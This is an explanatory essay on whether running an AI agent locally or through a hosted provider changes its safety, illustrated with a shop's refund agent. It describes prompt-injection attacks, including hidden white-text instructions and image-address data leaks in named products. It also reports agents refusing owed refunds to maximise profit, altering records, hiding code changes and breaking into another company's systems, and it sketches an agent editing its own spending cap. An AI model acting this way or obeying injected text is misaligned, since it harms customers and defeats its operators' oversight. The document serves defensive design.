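# Does It Matter for Safety Where an AI System Runs?

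## Where a model runs and how its output becomes an action

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it carry out actions, often many in a row, without a person approving each one. Companies use agents to answer customers, change records, write and run code, move money and operate machines. Many companies connect over the internet to a model running in its developer's data centre. Others run the model on rented cloud machines or their own servers, and a small enough model can run on a laptop or phone. Organisations that handle secrets sometimes run a model on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network.

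Where you can run a model depends partly on which model it is. Running one on your own hardware requires its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on suitable hardware. Other developers keep the weights and sell access to a hosted model, which they run with filters, monitoring and account controls. A download of a model's weights does not include these provider-side safeguards.

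People who build and buy agents disagree about how much it matters for safety where an agent runs, partly because "where it runs" can refer to at least five different places.

### From an email to a refund

Engineers usually define an agent as a model plus a harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, credits the popularity of this definition to a series of posts by Trivedy at LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents. The harness is everything except the model. It feeds the model input, reads its output and carries out the requested actions. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) even claims that the harness, not the model, determines what an agent can perceive and how it acts.

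A small online shop might use an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds through a payment service. A customer writes that her $38 kettle arrived cracked, and gives an order number.

The harness builds a request from the shop's standing instructions, the customer's email and a description of each tool the model may call, including the inputs the tool expects. The refund tool, for example, expects an order number and an amount. The harness sends this request to the inference site, where the model's computation runs. The model returns text, which may include a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page for developers who build on the company's Claude models. The shop's own code takes the inputs from the tool call,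 runs the operation and sends the result back to the model as further input.

In the kettle example, the model runs four times and makes three tool calls. Its first output is a request to look up the order, and the harness queries the database and returns the record. Its second is a request to refund $38. The harness passes this to the payment service with a credential, a secret key that identifies the shop, and the service moves the money. The third is a request to send the customer a reply, which the harness carries out. The fourth contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

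The model only produces text. Ordinary software handles the money, and the payment key never has to enter the model's input. According to Anthropic, Claude receives only a tool's description and the result of calling it, never the code behind it. A control can therefore be placed between the model's request and the action. Before a tool runs, a harness can check permissions, apply policy rules, validate the inputs or wait for a human (*Code as Agent Harness*, 2026). The component outside the model that allows or refuses each action before it happens is called the enforcement point. A shop doesn't have to have one, but without it, the software will issue any refund the model's output requests, as far as the key allows.

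### Five places that "location" can mean

*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a security review of 198 works on attacks and defences, treats the infrastructure a system runs on, the resources it can access and the origin of its input as separate design choices. For agents that act, five places are worth distinguishing.

The inference site is where the model computes, and the execution site is where software carries out the action the model requests. If the shop with the refund agent uses Claude, the model computes in a data centre that Anthropic chooses, while the refund code runs on the shop's server. Anthropic describes this separation as the normal case, covering the vast majority of tool calls. For web search, fetching web pages and running code in its own environment, however, Anthropic executes the tool itself, so the two sites are the same. A company that is neither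 the model's maker nor its user can also execute the action. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* displays the logos of seven outside firms, including Cloudflare and Modal, that supply sandboxes, the closed-off environments in which code written by a model runs.

Reach means every system, credential and network destination that an agent can use, directly or through another system. It can extend far beyond the machine the agent runs on. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, describes an invented scenario similar to the shop's. An organisation runs an agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up accounts. It adds a scheduling component from another company and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on permission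 decisions it stored earlier, and because little separates it from neighbouring agents, the attacker moves on to those that handle billing and refunds. The support agent stays on the same machine throughout, but its reach includes refunds, which are not part of its job.

The enforcement point can move independently of all this. When Anthropic runs a web search for the shop's agent, the search has usually finished before the shop's software sees any record of it, so a check in the shop's harness comes too late. The shop can control only what it set beforehand, such as whether the tool is switched on. For refunds, the check can be in the shop's code or at the payment service, whose operators may not know that a model is involved.

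Where each component runs matters even within a single operator's system. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes an older design in which the agent and the code it executes share one container with the customer's credentials, and a newer one that separates the harness from the sandbox and keeps the credentials away from the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* similarly advises that billing, audit logs and human review can be handled in the harness, outside any one container. The concern is presumably that code written by a model may be able to alter a check that runs in the same container.

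Legal jurisdiction is the least technical of the five, and a real case illustrates it. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026), OpenAI apologised in September for hacking Australian government websites in June, when it accessed non-public data and added files to the server. Wherever the computation happened, an American company had affected a system subject to Australian law. A company that chose its inference site with only its own regulator in mind would have missed this.

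### The usual deployments

The table lists the five places for each common way of running a model, using the refund agent as the example where it fits. These arrangements are typical, and a determined engineer could change any of them.

| Deployment | Inference site | Execution site | What the credentials reach | Enforcement point | Jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's API (access over the internet) | Provider's data centre | Shop's server; the provider's for built-in tools | Mailbox, orders, payment account | Shop's harness or the payment service; the provider for built-in tools | Shop's country, the provider's, the data centre's |
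| Rented cloud | Machines that the shop rents and configures | Usually the same cloud | Mailbox, orders, payment account | Shop's harness, the cloud's access rules or the payment service | Shop's country, the cloud company's, the data centre's |
| Own servers | Shop's machine room | Shop's machine room | Mailbox, orders, payment account | Shop's harness or network, or the payment service | Shop's country, and the payment service's for the money |
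| Own device | Laptop or phone | The same device | Whatever the logged-in user can open | Harness or operating system on the device, or the payment service | Wherever the device happens to be |
| Air-gapped network | Server inside the network | Inside the network | Inside systems only | Harness or a gateway inside | Operator's country |
| Model built into a machine | Chip in the machine | Motors, valves, brakes | The machine's controls, and any link to its maker | The machine's control unit | Where the machine stands, and its maker's country |

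The reach column is the same in the first three rows. If the shop moves its model from the provider's data centre to its own machine room, the same payment key still opens the same account. The move changes who handles the customers' emails and whose safeguards surround the model. The laptop may well give the agent more reach than any of these, because an agent working in someone's logged-in session can use whatever that person left open. The air gap does reduce reach, but it does so by cutting the agent off from the payment service, so the agent can't issue refunds. At most, it could draw up a list of refunds for an employee to carry across and enter by hand.

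### What can go wrong

If the shop hands over the payment key and installs no check, the most ordinary failure is a mistake. According to the Australian guidance, language models make mistakes quite often, and when they lack knowledge they tend to fill in something plausible, usually without marking it as a guess. In the shop, that might mean a refund on the wrong order, a refund of $380 instead of $38, or a second refund because the confirmation of the first got lost. Agents have also made poor decisions with real money. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a test in which a Claude agent ran a kiosk in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* with a starting balance of $1,000. The agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish, and went broke. The kiosk stood among the journalists who were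 testing it, so some of those orders may have resulted as much from coaxing as from misjudgement.

Prompt injection is a hostile form of coaxing in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, to make it act against its user. It works because the model receives the shop's instructions and a stranger's email in the same stream of text and can't reliably tell which words carry authority. The agencies give the example of a phishing email that gets a mail-reading agent to download malware. In the shop's case, a complaint about a kettle might include an instruction, perhaps in white letters on a white background, to refund the last twenty orders to a new card. Security people call the general pattern a confused deputy, meaning that someone with few privileges gets a trusted party with many to act for them. Here, any customer can write to an agent that calls the payment service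 with the shop's key, which the customer couldn't do directly. OpenAI tells developers to assume that such attempts will happen.

An agent can also fail without a mistake or an attacker, by pursuing its goal in a way its owner never wanted. The agencies call this specification gaming, and their example is an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and switches off security updates to avoid reboots. There is evidence of similar behaviour with refunds, although it is simulated. Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run businesses, gives a model $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. Its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 refused customers' refunds and xAI's Grok 4.7 refused most of them. An earlier model, Opus 5, paid out $8.54 in refunds over six competitive runs, while OpenAI's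 GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In one run, Opus 5's reasoning was that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty.

No real customer lost anything in these runs, and a sensible shop would give more careful instructions than just to make money. Still, the vending machine is not an isolated case, since researchers at Anthropic found agents altering records and hiding a code change in other simulated deployments. The refund case is also hard to address by blocking bad actions, because the harm comes from an action the agent doesn't take.

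### Three controls and three positions

Most proposals for limiting the damage are versions of a few old ideas. An allowlist is a list of permitted tools, inputs or destinations, and the enforcement point refuses everything else. An action bound is a fixed limit on the size, rate or running total of actions, such as a cap on any single refund, or on the physical range of a machine. A kill switch is a way to halt a running system from outside, without its cooperation. The Australian guidance recommends a version of each, including approved lists of tools, rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks, and live monitoring with the ability to interrupt. It also recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A refund agent handles money and home addresses, so on a strict reading the shop should not have one, or should have a person approve each payment.

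A shop that goes ahead anyway on a limited budget will get conflicting advice about how to spend it. One view is that running the model on the shop's own premises is safer, because the shop controls the machines and data and doesn't depend on an outside provider. Another is that safety comes from limits on actions, since a cap at the enforcement point holds wherever the model runs and whatever it outputs. A third is that the model's maker matters most, because training affects how often the model errs, how easily hidden instructions can redirect it, and whether it answers the refund emails at all.

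## The case for running models on one's own premises

When the shop's refund agent uses a hosted model, every customer email it answers goes to another company, including the customer's name, her order and anything else she wrote. If the shop runs the model on its own premises, no model provider receives the email. For some organisations, this is reason enough to run models locally. A hospital whose agent calls a cloud model sends patient data outside the building with every request, and *System 1 agents* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2026) names this as one of two obstacles that keep agents out of clinical use. The other obstacle, that language models invent details, also applies to local models.

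Residency rules, which limit the countries where an organisation may store or process certain data, also favour local models. European data-protection law, for example, restricts the transfer of health data out of the Union. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper about small models that work without any cloud service, points out that a local model can process a record where it already is. It also gives an example from legal practice, where, according to the American Bar Association's ethics committee, a lawyer needs a client's informed consent before putting the client's confidences into an AI tool that learns from its users.

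A hospital can use a hosted model without breaking these rules if it signs a contract with the provider that covers health data. Alkiek and colleagues point out that such a contract takes legal review, an IT team and a budget for every query, which many organisations can't supply. But a hospital without an IT team will also struggle to run a model server. The better argument for a local model is that the hospital doesn't have to trust a provider with its records. A contract limits what the provider may do with them, but the hospital mostly has to take the provider's word that it complied.

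### When a provider withdraws a model or refuses the work

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI. The stated reason was a possible jailbreak, a way past the models' restrictions on cyber security work, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser's essay on US export controls. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone until the US government lifted the controls on 1 July.

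*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey white paper, uses this episode to make the fullest argument for local models. Woodward and Rogoyski expect defenders of national infrastructure to need frontier models, the most capable available, because attackers already use them. A few firms in two countries make these models, and the June order showed that one of the two governments can cut off its own allies within days. Businesses and government users abroad had no warning and no contractual remedy. A country could in principle train its own frontier model, but the cost of keeping up with the leaders grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year, and two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power for such models. Most countries can afford what Woodward and Rogoyski call sovereignty at the level of inference, where a country controls the machines on which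 it runs models that others trained.

The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), the press release for the paper, calls the danger a "foreign kill switch" and puts local deployment first among five recommendations. It adds that a model could also disappear for commercial reasons, since some leading laboratories depend on huge investment. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

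The argument is good, but it applies only to models whose weights you hold. A machine room in Britain would not have kept Fable 5 running, because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights. In practice, this is an argument for using open-weight models and hosting them locally.

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, notes that Anthropic left its other models running during the withdrawal, so the refund agent could probably have moved to an older Claude model the same day. A government that relied on Mythos 5 to find security holes in its power grid's software would have lost more.

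Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge in the Surrey paper that the open-weight fallback has technical and political weaknesses. They cite a joint British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. It completed the break-in in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven of ten for the strongest closed models. The assessors had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so a paying customer might see a smaller gap. The United States has also reportedly considered restricting Americans' access to Chinese open models. If its allies followed, the American government would control both their main supply and their fallback. Companies would still have any weights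 they had already downloaded, but using them could become illegal.

A provider can also keep its model running but refuse a particular job. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to reconstruct the attack by sending material from a log of more than 17,000 recorded events to leading models through commercial APIs. The material was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on their own infrastructure, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the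 attacker's data, and the stolen credentials mentioned in it, inside the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident, but adds that the episode is no argument against safety measures on hosted models.

Hugging Face distributes open-weight models, so it has some interest in this lesson, but its account is specific and nobody involved seems to dispute it. It is less clear what the account shows about location. According to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, OpenAI afterwards admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which lets approved defenders use its models for this kind of work. OpenAI could therefore have allowed the analysis all along, and the obstacle was its policy on who may use its models for what. Still, permission that arrives the following week is little help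 to people in the middle of an intrusion.

GLM-5.2 is also much larger than what most people picture as a local model. Forkast, a trade publication, puts it at 744 billion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up about 372 gigabytes and would need eight graphics cards with 48 gigabytes each. Hugging Face had that kind of hardware, but the shop almost certainly doesn't.

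Another advantage of local weights is that they stay the same until their owner replaces them. A customer of a hosted model can't count on this. CNA reports that Fable 5 passes cyber security queries to an older model, so the model that answers isn't always the one the customer chose. If the shop tests its agent on last year's complaints and then freezes the weights and the software around them, the results still apply to the agent it is running six months later. But the model's flaws also remain, including its vulnerability to any hijacking trick that attackers discover in the meantime.

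### What a local model adds to a closed network

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) appears to give local models a more direct role in safety. On 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned actions, it published interim advice on agents, to be replaced eventually by formal guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* and Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* both report that the advice describes four levels of network restriction, ranging from unrestricted access to a locally hosted model with no external network access for the agent.

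The levels in between presumably tighten access by degrees, and other parts of the advice suggest how. The NCSC recommends blocking connections by default and allowlisting only the required ones. Where an allowlist gives too little control, it suggests routing all traffic through a proxy server that asks a person to approve anything outside agreed limits. It doesn't expect every organisation to adopt the strictest level, and advises each to decide first how much autonomy the agent needs and how much risk it can accept. For particularly risky work, the NCSC considers a disconnected environment the most robust choice, with all the tools and information downloaded in advance.

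The top level combines a local model with no network connection, so safety that comes from the missing network can be mistaken for a benefit of the local model. The two are paired because an agent has to call its model at every step, as the refund agent did four times over one kettle. If the model is in a provider's data centre, the network can't be closed completely. The developer simedw (2026) describes what tends to follow in *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*. You give the agent internet access so that it can reach its model, and now it can also send your secrets to a random server.

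A more careful operator opens a single connection. NVIDIA (2026) describes this arrangement in the documentation for OpenShell, its software for running agents in sandboxes. OpenShell blocks every outbound connection by default, including the agent's calls to an outside model. The operator can either add the provider's address to the list of permitted destinations or route the calls to a model on its own infrastructure. NVIDIA is selling a product, but its design separates the decision to restrict the agent's connections from the decision about where to run the model. The top of the NCSC's ladder combines these decisions, while separating them gives four possible arrangements.

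| | Network open | Network closed by default |
|---|---|---|
| Remote model | The provider receives every prompt. The agent can contact any address. | The provider receives every prompt. The agent can contact the provider and nothing else. |
| Local model | No provider receives the prompts. The agent can still contact any address, so a hijacked agent can send the same data out itself. | The agent can contact nothing outside. This is the top of the NCSC's ladder. |

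Most of the protection comes from closing the network. If a shop moves its model in-house but leaves the network open, its agent can still email the whole customer list to a stranger. If the network is already closed, the change of location adds protection by removing one remaining connection.

An agent whose only outside connection is to the provider can still reach the web if the provider runs searches for it, unless the shop switches the search tool off. A hijacked program in the sandbox might also use the permitted address to upload files to an attacker's account with the provider, if nothing checks whose account it is. For a weapons laboratory, removing this connection could easily justify the cost of the hardware.

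The refund agent gains much less from a local model. It needs outside connections to the mailbox, the payment service and the model provider, and running the model locally removes only the last. Hostile emails still arrive through the mailbox, and money still leaves through the payment service.

The NCSC's advice also complicates the case for running everything on one local machine. It recommends running an agent's actions separately from the inference service where possible, because agents may find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them. A local model should therefore run separately from the code its output triggers. A hosted model already does, but an organization that puts both on one server loses that separation and has to recreate it.

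### Confidentiality, availability and the safety of actions

The benefits so far mostly concern confidentiality and availability. Keeping emails away from a provider, complying with residency rules and removing the last network connection protect confidentiality, since they determine who can see the data. Protection against withdrawal and refusal improves availability, meaning that the agent works when someone needs it. So does the ability to run without an internet connection, which Alkiek and colleagues also list as an advantage of local models. None of these benefits affects whether the agent makes mistakes, such as refunding $380 instead of $38.

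Running a model locally has a few benefits for the safety of its actions. The fixed version helps indirectly, because it keeps old test results valid. A closed network with no exceptions also stops a hijacked agent from attacking outside systems, but nearly all of that protection comes from closing the network. Running the model locally only removes the need for the last exception, the connection to the model provider. The owner of a local machine can disconnect it, which supporters sometimes cite as an advantage, but a shop with a hosted model can also stop its own harness or block the connection to the provider.

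The best reason to count availability as part of safety is that defenders need working models. While Hugging Face's staff were locked out of the hosted models, they understood less about an intruder with access to their systems. The shop has a smaller version of this problem. If its model becomes unavailable after a refund goes through but before the customer is told, she will probably write again, and the agent may refund her twice. A local model would remove that particular cause of double refunds, but keeping a record of refunded orders would also prevent them.

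Woodward and Rogoyski don't really claim more than this. They treat containment, or keeping a capable system within the limits its operator intended, as a separate problem that accounts for much of the near-term risk. They argue that any organisation can practise it on its own infrastructure without owning a frontier model. The Australian government's advice on testing agents for cyber security work, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), is consistent with this. Its key actions are to work out how an agent could misuse its access, limit permissions, use credentials that expire quickly, rehearse emergency shutdown and learn from incidents. Running the model locally isn't among them. The advice covers test environments rather than agents in daily use, but one would expect location to matter most in a test with reduced safeguards.

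### What a local server still depends on

An agent whose model runs locally can still use remote services. The tools that Tzanis and Klontzas gave their local agents include seven for searching ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register of medical trials, and seven for ChEMBL, a chemical database. In their experiment the agents only chose tools and never ran them, so nothing left the workstation. A hospital that used the same agent for real work would send a query to an outside server whenever a doctor asked about trials. A query that combines a rare disease with an age and a town comes close to identifying the patient.

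A server also needs maintenance. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-assisted attacks seen so far relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and services left exposed to the internet. A small shop that buys a model server has one more machine to protect against these weaknesses. Its customers' emails may well be safer with a provider that employs a security team than on a server that nobody updates.

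### Errors in models that fit local hardware

A more serious objection is that small models make more mistakes. Alkiek and colleagues put the limit on model size for a laptop or phone at a few billion parameters. They tested a 4-billion-parameter model on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. It answered 78.8% correctly when it replied at once and 86.2% when it reasoned first. Reasoning raised the average time from about 10 seconds to 81, even on a data-centre graphics card.

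The proposed remedy is to train the model so that its internal state predicts whether its answer will be right. Software reads the prediction and has the model reason only when a quick answer looks doubtful. This reached 85.7% in 33 seconds. The software can also withhold an answer that looks wrong and pass the question to a person. That suits a clinic where a doctor is available, but an agent processing refunds overnight would have to leave the difficult ones until morning.

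In November 2026, Tzanis and Klontzas tested language models on filling in tool calls, which is a different task from answering exam questions. They ran nine open-weight models, each with reasoning on and off (18 settings in all), on a workstation with a single 48-gigabyte graphics card. The models could choose among 157 tools for medical imaging and biomedical research. The main test had 1,645 requests that contained everything a tool needed and 307 that no tool could serve. In a further 174 requests, the researchers left out a value the tool required.

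The best configuration, the 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 without reasoning, handled 91.3% of the main requests entirely correctly. But across the 18 configurations, between 5.5% and 19.7% of tool calls contained at least one invented value, meaning one found in neither the request nor the tool's description. Most were for options the user hadn't mentioned, such as file paths and technical settings, and reasoning didn't eliminate them. Some of these guesses may have been sensible, but the automatic check also missed some errors because it accepted any value that appeared in the request, even if the model used it in the wrong place.

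The incomplete requests are more worrying for a shop, because customers often leave things out. If the kettle's owner forgot her order number, the agent should ask her for it. In the study, no language model setting handled more than 5.7% of incomplete requests correctly. The models often answered without calling a tool, which is fairly harmless. But the worst setting invented the missing value in 62.1% of cases, and even the most accurate setting did so in 27.6%. An invented order number might belong to somebody else's order.

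These figures show that local models err often enough to need checking, but not that they do worse than hosted ones, because Tzanis and Klontzas tested no hosted model. They also sent each request without any standing instructions, whereas a real harness would at least tell the model not to guess. The evidence that small models err more comes mainly from general comparisons of ability.

Tzanis and Klontzas also tested a remedy that leaves the model where it is. They built a second kind of agent, which ran on the same graphics card and never wrote text. Ordinary code turned each request into multiple-choice questions, with options taken from the request and the tool's description, and a model picked among them. If a required value was missing, the code asked the user for it. These agents invented no values in 10,888 calls, and the best of them got 93.9% of the main requests entirely right.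 The accuracy figure may be too high, because the researchers were testing their own method on requests they had mostly written themselves. The absence of invented values follows from the design, since the code never offered the model an invented option.

The agents could still choose the wrong real value. In two to six of the incomplete requests, depending on the agent, they filled the gap with another value from the request. In the shop, an agent built this way couldn't make up an order number, but if the customer's email also mentioned a toaster she bought last year, it might refund the toaster.

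## The case that limits on actions matter and location does not

If a shop's AI agent refunds a toaster instead of a kettle, the mistake costs the shop the price of a toaster. A similar mistake costs far more if the agent can also empty the payment account. People who prioritise limits on actions therefore treat whether the agent runs in a data centre or a machine room as a question of privacy, cost and convenience.

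Many researchers who build defences for agents do so by limiting what the agents can do. According to *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper about agents that plan machine maintenance, the dominant defence is a deterministic policy outside the model. Such a policy applies fixed rules, so the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer.

### Expected harm and worst-case harm

A little notation makes the argument easier to check. Suppose the agent is handling one email. Let *a* be an action it might request, *p*(*a*) the chance that the model requests it, and *h*(*a*) the harm it would do, in dollars. The enforcement point allows a set of actions, *A*, and refuses everything else. The expected harm per email is

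*E* = Σ *p*(*a*) × *h*(*a*), summed over every action *a* in *A*

and the worst case is the largest *h*(*a*) in *A*.

The model's training and its input, such as a customer's email, determine how likely it is to attempt each action. The enforcement point determines which actions are possible. The inference site affects neither. Given the same input, the same weights produce the same probabilities in a data centre as on a computer in a cupboard, apart from small numerical differences between machines.

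Suppose the agent refunds the wrong $38 order on one email in a hundred and refunds $380 instead of $38 on one in a thousand. On one in ten thousand, a hidden instruction gets it to send the account's whole $5,000 to a stranger. These errors cost an average of 38, 34 and 50 cents per email, or $1.22 in total. If the payment service refuses any refund over $100, the $380 refund fails. The hijacked agent can still request $100, which costs an average of one cent per email. The expected loss falls to 39 cents per email, and the largest single loss falls from $5,000 to $100. Nearly all of the remaining 39 cents comes from refunds on the wrong order, which the cap doesn't block.

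The worst case doesn't depend on how likely it is, so the shop can work it out without knowing anything about the model, by asking what a thief would do with the agent's tools. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* likewise treats the impact of a successful injection as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. The NCSC expects some risk of injection to remain whatever product a company buys, and wants designers to focus on safeguards that limit actions without relying on a language model. Such limits also hold if someone breaks into the model's server and writes its output by hand.

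The formula covers only the agent's actions, so it leaves out any harm from sending customers' emails to a provider. Location can also affect the chances indirectly, because a shop that moves to its own hardware loses the provider's filters and may have to switch to a smaller model. Limits on actions also don't help customers whose refund emails the agent ignores.

### What the argument assumes

The worst case is as small as the formula implies only if three conditions hold, each harder to arrange than it sounds: every action passes through the enforcement point, the agent can't alter that point or its own permissions, and the policy covers sequences of actions as well as single ones.

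In security engineering, a reference monitor is a component that checks every action. *Kairos* (2026) describes one that sits where data enters and leaves the host machine, so it handles every event in both directions. A simpler check is enough for the refund agent, because the harness can read what each tool call would do.

An agent with a command line is a harder case. According to *Tether* (2026), existing agent monitors assume structured calls with known meanings and explicit targets, but typed commands often lack these. A command that starts a script may not show which file the script reads or what address it sends the contents to. *Tether* therefore watches the requests the running program makes to the operating system and infers from them when it is reading, copying or uploading something.

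Many commercial harnesses have a second language model review proposed commands instead. This lowers expected harm, because a harmful command has to get past two models. It does not reduce the worst-case harm, because the reviewer will let some harmful commands through, and the worst of these may be as bad as anything the agent could do with no reviewer.

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe what is needed to keep an agent from altering its own limits. Agenra is a language for writing policies, and the central functions of its checker have machine-checked proofs. The agent may propose tool calls but may not change the policy or issue approvals, and the checker and the path from it to the tools must be protected from modification. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation only partly meets these requirements. The agent and the checker run in the same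 Python program, and the boundary between them is a convention that doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code. An agent that only calls tools stays within that boundary, but one that can run its own code in the program could presumably rewrite the checker.

If the shop's only limit is a $100 cap on each refund, a hijacked agent can still empty the $5,000 account with fifty refunds that each pass the check. The worst case should therefore be the most harmful sequence of permitted actions.

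Enforcing a policy of this kind requires a record of what the agent has already done. Agenra's checker deducts each attempt from a quota before the tool runs, and it doesn't restore the quota if the tool then fails or its confirmation gets lost. A shop that allowed one refund per order this way would avoid double refunds, but a customer whose refund actually failed would have to wait for an employee to fix it.

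Even a harmless-looking change to such a policy can go wrong. Shivakumar and colleagues illustrate this with file deletions, but the same problem can arise with refunds. Suppose a policy grants one refund for a toaster order and one for a kettle order, and the checker uses the first grant that fits. Someone then widens the toaster grant to cover either order. If the agent refunds the kettle first, the checker counts this against the widened grant. The toaster can then no longer be refunded, because the remaining grant covers only the kettle, which could be refunded twice. A single test refund wouldn't reveal either problem. In a test on 51 policy changes, which the researchers wrote themselves, Agenra's automatic checks approved all 21 that kept every legitimate sequence working and none of the 30 that broke one. These checks don't establish safety, since raising a quota keeps every legitimate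 sequence working but also permits an extra payment.

### Moving the refund agent from the cloud to a laptop

To see what difference location makes, suppose the shop starts with an open-weight model that a provider hosts. It then downloads the same weights and moves the agent to a server in its own building, and later to an employee's laptop.

On the company server, the chances, the permitted actions and the harm of each action stay nearly the same, but the shop loses the provider's filters and has to defend the machine that runs the model. *Local models do not stop data exfiltration*, by the AI security firm PromptArmor, lists what this defense involves, including dealing with malware hidden in model files and attacks that overload the server, both of which a provider would otherwise handle.

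The laptop changes more, because the harness moves there too, along with the mailbox login, the payment key and the check itself.

| | Provider's API | Company server | Laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong request | Depends on the weights, the input and any provider filters | Same weights and input, no provider filters | Higher if the shop needs a smaller model |
| What the payment key allows | Any refund the account can cover | Same | Same |
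| What else the agent can reach | Mailbox and order records | Same | Anything the logged-in employee can open |
| Who can change a cap in the shop's harness | The shop's administrators | The shop's administrators | The employee, and the agent if it can run commands |
| Who can change a cap at the payment service | The payment service and whoever manages the shop's account | Same | Same, if the manager's login isn't on the laptop |
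| Who can read the emails | Shop and provider | Shop | Shop |
| Who defends the model server | Provider | Shop | The employee |

Location matters again in the row about changing the harness cap, because where the agent runs can affect whether it can change the cap. Suppose the cap is a number in a settings file that belongs to the employee's account, and the agent runs under that account with a command line. The agent requests a $120 refund that a customer is owed, gets an error, looks for the cause and edits the file. No attacker is involved, and the agent may even report that it fixed a configuration problem.

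The cap fails because the agent acts on the same machine and under the same account as the check that enforces it, whether the model runs on the laptop or is hosted elsewhere. A company server that runs everything under one account has the same weakness, and a laptop can avoid it by running the agent under a restricted account or in a sandbox. The shop could also set the cap at the payment service, where the agent can't change it, wherever the agent runs.

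In this argument, it doesn't matter where the model's inference runs, but it still matters where its actions are executed and where the limits on them are enforced. People often move all three at once when they "run it locally", which makes it easy to credit or blame the wrong one.

### Flaws in products that people use

PromptArmor's review lists 20 vulnerabilities that the firm found in products from 16 vendors, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Slack, and published between December 2023 and August 2026. Most let an attacker extract private data, and in a few, the product could download and run malware. The firm concludes that none of the flaws stemmed from where the model was hosted, and it names the component at fault in each case.

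Most of its labels fall into two groups. In ten cases, an approval step failed, for example because the product acted before the user had agreed. In nine cases, including one that also had an approval failure, the fault was in how the product displayed the model's output. The remaining two involved a sandbox's network controls and a browser tool.

Displaying a model's reply can carry out an action that no enforcement point checks. Hidden instructions get the model to include an image in its reply, with private data written into the image's address. When the application fetches the image to display it, the request sends the data to the attacker's server. In the shop, this could happen on the screen where an employee reviews the agent's replies. The model would have made no tool call, and the cap on refunds would not prevent the leak.

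The clearest case for the argument that location does not matter is Ollama, a popular application for running models on your own computer. PromptArmor's *Unpatched Ollama Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a user who asks the model about a web page that contains instructions in tiny white letters on a white background. The model follows them and outputs HTML, the code web pages are made of. The desktop application displays this code as a live page, so the attacker's site covers the whole window and stays there after the user restarts the program. Any password typed into the page goes to the attacker. A related attack uses the application's web tool to send out the contents of documents the user has uploaded. Neither attack requires the user to approve anything. The fix is to treat the model's output as plain text, or to stop the page from making network requests. PromptArmor says it told Ollama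 in December 2025, wrote four more times, and published in May 2026 without receiving a reply.

Simon Willison, a software developer who comments on such attacks, describes another of the 20. An email with hidden instructions got the assistant in Superhuman, an email program, to submit the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker's Google Form. The program allowed images only from approved addresses, but one of these was a Google domain that also hosts forms. Superhuman treated the flaw as urgent and issued a fix.

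PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI vendors, so it gains if companies worry about flaws in applications, and it chose which of its findings to list. A more serious limitation is that the review identifies only one of the 20 products, Ollama, as running models locally. Most of the others are online services, and Willison's commentary shows that Google's coding tool used Google's own Gemini model. The review gives no hosting details for the rest. Even for Ollama, the firm doesn't name the model or say where it ran in the test.

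If nearly all the products used hosted models, the list can't show whether local products have fewer flaws. It would also omit most of the failures that hosting might cause, such as a breach of a provider's records, because the firm examined applications. The Ollama case still shows that using a local model doesn't prevent data theft, since the application would have displayed the attacker's page whatever model produced the code. But one case can't show how often local applications fail.

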